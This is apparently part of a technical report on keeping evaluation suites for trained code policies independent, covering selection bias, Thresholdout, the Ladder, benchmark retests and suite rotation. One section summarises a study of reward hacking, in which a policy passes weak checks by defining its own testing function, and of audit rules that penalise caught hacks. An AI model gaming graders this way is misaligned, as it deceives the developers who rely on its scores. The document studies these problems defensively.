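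## How repeated use and feedback wear out an audit suite

An audit suite that shares no tests with the training suite can still lose its independence through use. Whenever a developer makes decisions based on audit results, the resulting policies are partly fitted to the audit.

In the mildest case, a developer trains several policies, scores each on the audit suite and keeps the one that scores highest. Even though no audit test determined a reward, the chosen policy's score overstates its true performance on average.

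Repairing a grader in response to an audit leaks more information from the audit suite into training. Suppose the audit shows that a policy's program for MBPP task 11 fails on "hellolloll". If the developer adds that test to the training suite, comparing the two suites' inputs will reveal the overlap. If the developer instead adds "banana", which contains the letter "a" three times, the comparison will find no overlap, even though training now covers the mistake that the audit test was meant to catch.

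The developer can also pay reward from the audit suite itself, which turns it into a second training suite.

### The best of 20 equal candidates

Suppose an audit has 128 tasks, as many as Zhang's held-out MBPP set. A policy writes one program per task, and its true pass rate on tasks of this kind is 60%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{128}} \approx 0.043$$

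or 4.3 points. Now suppose a developer scores 20 candidates that all have a true pass rate of 60%, and their errors are independent. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate looks about 8 points too good. The developer reports 68% for a policy that is no better than the other 19.

This can distort a comparison between graders. If one arm reports the best of 20 such checkpoints and the other the best of 5, the first gets a bonus of 8.1 points and the second 5.0. The resulting 3-point lead is twice the loss that Zhang considered harmful.

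Real candidates are rarely independent. Successive checkpoints of one run solve mostly the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their scores together and has little effect on which one wins. The bias depends on how often two candidates disagree, meaning that one passes a task and the other fails it. If every pair of equally good candidates disagrees on a share $d$ of the $n$ tasks, the best of 20 looks too good by about

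$$1.87\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Unrelated candidates with a pass rate of 60% disagree on 48% of tasks, which gives the 8-point bias above. The bias falls to 4.5 points if the candidates disagree on 15% of tasks, and to 2.6 points if they disagree on 5%.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often 66 image classifiers agreed in being right or wrong on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They also proved that a test set can withstand more use when the models are this similar.

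### When each candidate depends on earlier answers

If the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance, as assumed so far, the largest error among $k$ candidates grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, as Mania and colleagues explain. If each candidate can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.7 and the second by 10.

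In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) illustrate the danger with an experiment on artificial data. They generated examples with 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept those with a large enough correlation of the same sign in the holdout set. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier.

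This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set and 50% on fresh data. The analyst had used the holdout set only to confirm findings, but each confirmation let in a little of the set's random noise, and the classifier added up 500 of these small contributions. A developer who keeps many small changes to a grader because each one slightly raises the audit score runs the same risk.

### The reusable holdout

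Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to sit between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only by asking questions, such as how accurate a classifier is. The algorithm answers each question as follows:

1. It computes the classifier's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
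3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random, so the analyst can't work out the holdout accuracy by probing near the boundary. With high probability, no matter how the analyst picks the questions, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that reveal overfitting has to grow more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment above, with a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set.

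An auditor of trained policies would have to adapt this method. Training scores come from different tests, so they would differ from the audit scores almost every time and quickly use up the budget. The proof allows the first estimate to come from any other source, so the auditor could take it from a second suite of the same kind as the sealed one.

The guarantee also requires a very large suite. By the theorem's formula, an auditor needs about 55 million independent tasks to answer 100 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment worked with 10,000 examples, but most audits have only a few hundred tasks.

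### The Ladder

Competition organizers need less than Thresholdout provides, because a leaderboard only has to report each team's best score correctly. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for this purpose:

1. The organizer chooses a step size, such as 5 points.
2. When a submission arrives, the organizer scores it privately.
3. If it beats the team's best published score by more than the step, the organizer publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
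4. Otherwise, the organizer publishes the old best score again.

With a step of 5 points, a score can improve only about 20 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt prove that after $k$ submissions to a test set of $n$ examples, the error in the best score is at most proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack on hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the vote's score rose far above chance, although it did no better than chance on labels the leaderboard didn't use. Under the Ladder, this gap stayed small. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the usual method.

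Like Thresholdout's guarantee, the Ladder's requires too many tasks for a small audit suite. Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 33,000 tasks to keep the error for 20 submissions within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a 5-point step. If the 20 candidates are fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 330 tasks for the same error and confidence. A developer with a small suite therefore gains far more from committing to a list of candidates than from using a special method to release scores.

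A variant without a fixed step is more practical, though Blum and Hardt call its significance test a heuristic. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. With 128 tasks and policies that disagree on 15% of them, the improvement must exceed 3.4 points.

The Ladder has two other weaknesses for this kind of audit. It repeats the old best score when a policy gets worse, so it would hide the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues found in their gold scores. It also protects each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sample requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs many training runs in parallel is like a competitor with many accounts.

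### What retests of old benchmarks found

In practice, years of reuse did much less damage than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, after researchers had tuned models on both for almost a decade. They followed the original collection and labeling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models.

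| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |

Later models lost the least accuracy, even though researchers had had more chances to fit them to the old test set, which suggests that reuse did not cause the drops. On CIFAR-10, each point of accuracy gained on the old set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking of models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test set when the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images.

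Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test set throughout the competition, and the other part determines the final ranking. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, scores on the two parts nearly always agreed closely. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the differences were typically under 1 point.

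Among the exceptions, one competition had only 90 examples in its public test set. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from only 12 projects, so it could have a milder form of this problem.

One explanation, which Blum and Hardt had already suggested, is that someone who uses a test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is unknowingly following the Ladder. Another is that the models are similar. Later work on tuning is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that about 60% of tuning runs showed no harm from choosing settings by validation score.

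### Does this carry over to trained policies?

The ImageNet finding applies best to a developer who compares a few checkpoints and sees only their total scores. Researchers used ImageNet in the same way, and checkpoints of one run are probably at least as similar as 66 separately designed classifiers. Majority-vote attacks are also harder with programs than with yes-or-no labels, because random guesses almost never pass.

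Test set size is the main reason for caution. The ImageNet set that researchers reused has 50,000 images, while Zhang's two held-out sets have 292 tasks in total. The Kaggle results also did not hold for small test sets.

Developers of graders also usually see more than a total score. They read the failed programs and the tests those programs failed, and a single test can reveal a whole class of mistakes. The image and Kaggle studies provide no evidence about feedback this detailed.

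The Kaggle evidence is even less relevant once audit results determine the reward. A Kaggle competitor receives one average score per submission. In a run like Zhang's, with 400 steps of 16 programs, the training algorithm receives 6,400 separate verdicts and changes the policy after each step to earn more reward. Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy scores kept rising while gold scores fell is better evidence of what such optimization can do.

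### Paying reward from the stronger check

A developer might accept this drawback, because a strong check that affects training can prevent exploits instead of only counting them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this when the strong check is too expensive to run on every answer. A weak check grades every answer, and the strong check examines only some of those that pass. The paper calls an answer a hack if it passes the weak check but fails the strong one.

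Their rule sets the strong check's budget at a fixed share of the answers that pass the weak check, so the budget shrinks as hacking disappears. The strong check examines whole groups of answers to the same prompt, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes. A hack that it catches receives a penalty of $2b - a$, where $a$ is the reward for passing the weak check and $b$ is the reward for failing it.

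The order follows from how GRPO computes advantages. A hack that is the only pass among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.75, while a hack that is one of 12 passes has an advantage of 0.56. Catching the first hack therefore avoids reinforcing the wrong behavior much more strongly than catching the second.

The penalty matters when every passing answer in a group is a hack. In one of their environments, $a$ is 3.5 and $b$ is 0.5. If caught hacks received 0.5, every answer in such a group would have the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. With a penalty of −2.5, the hacks score 3 points below the other answers instead of 3 points above, so training discourages them as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged them.

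Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems, where it could pass the weak check by defining its own testing function. At the start of training, about a quarter of its answers were hacks. The table shows results from the last 10 of 40 training steps and gives a range wherever there were three runs.

| Which passes the strong check examined | Answers that were hacks |
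|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% |
| A third of passes, chosen one by one at random | 46–56% |
| A third of passes, in whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| A third of passes, in groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

The fewest-passes rule also used about half as many strong checks as either random method, but it needs a minimum budget. With a tenth of the passes instead of a third, hacking stayed above 40% in both runs.

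On new problems, the policies trained with random groups hacked in 49% to 62% of their answers, while those trained with the fewest-passes rule did so in at most 0.3%. But the share of correct answers hardly differed, because most of the policies' other answers solved the problem and also defined a testing function. An auditor who looked only at accuracy on held-out problems would have missed the hacking.

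Held-out accuracy exposed a different problem in the Countdown-Code arithmetic game. Two alternative methods checked a random sample and scaled up the resulting corrections to match, on average, those from checking everything. Both reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but their policies' held-out accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than that of policies trained with the fewest-passes rule. In some runs, many answers had grown long enough to hit the length limit, and the training measures of hacking and correctness had not revealed this.

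A developer who trains this way still needs held-out problems, because the strong check's results on the training problems have influenced the reward. Li and colleagues assume that their strong check is reliable, and warn that training would push a policy toward any blind spot in the check. They also graded the held-out problems with the same kind of strong check, which is reasonable in an arithmetic game, where the check is almost exact. For ordinary programs, exploiting a blind spot that was rewarded in training would also raise the held-out score, so the final audit should use tests from another source. The training runs in the study were also too short to show whether hacking would return later.

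### Sealed, rotated and versioned suites

The remedies protect against different kinds of wear.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and sealed suites | Fewer tasks in each | Selection bias in the final score | Errors common to both suites |
| Limited queries | Slower debugging | Gradual fitting to the audit | Bias from choosing among the permitted scores |
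| Access log | Little | Undisclosed reuse | The reuse itself |
| Newly written tests | Skilled labor | Fitting to tests that developers know | Differences in difficulty |
| Rescoring old policies | Storage and computing time | False comparisons between versions | Fitting to the new version |

A developer with two separate suites uses the development suite to choose checkpoints and repair graders, then runs the sealed suite once on the final choice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the ideal as keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The sealed score then has no selection bias, but it is noisier. Splitting 128 tasks in half raises the standard error from 4.3 points to 6.1. The split is still usually worthwhile, because a reader can allow for a known standard error but not for a bias of unknown size.

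A developer with enough tasks can add a stage between the two. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a four-way split that would also work for test suites: training data, a validation set that the developer can study in detail, a second validation set that returns only a summary score, and a final test set. The developer can use the second validation set to detect overfitting to the first without seeing individual answers.

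Limiting queries means limiting both how often developers can get a score and how much they learn each time. Withholding the list of failed tests probably matters most. Rounding the scores is less useful on a small suite, because Blum and Hardt's attack works as long as scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. With 128 tasks that is 8.8 percentage points, so rounding coarsely enough to stop the attack would also hide most of the differences between graders worth measuring.

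An access log takes almost no effort to keep and makes the other numbers interpretable, though it does not stop the suite from wearing out. If the log shows that a developer scored 20 checkpoints, a reader can estimate the selection bias with the formula above. Without the log, a reader can't tell whether a single reported score was the first attempt or the best of 20. The log should also record who has read individual tests, because those people may write training tests that resemble them.

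Every suite that people use to make decisions eventually needs replacing. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to a validation set after each round, so the work that went into it isn't wasted. New tests need the same validation and overlap checks as the old ones, which takes a lot of work. Engineers repairing SWE-bench Pro, for example, spent about 50 minutes on each task they fixed or retired.

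Correcting the suite can also bias the comparison. If a developer checks only the tests that a favored policy failed and removes the faulty ones, that policy's score can only rise, while faulty tests that only its rival failed stay in the suite. Someone who doesn't know which policy failed which test should decide what to remove, and every policy should be scored on the corrected suite.

After any change to the suite, the auditor should give it a new version number and rescore the old policies on it. If only the tests are new, the auditor can rescore saved programs, but new tasks require running the old policies again, so the auditor has to keep their weights. Comparing scores across versions can mislead, as the CIFAR-10 results show. Wide ResNet's 89.7% on the new test set is lower than VGG's 93.0% on the original, although Wide ResNet is the better model on both.
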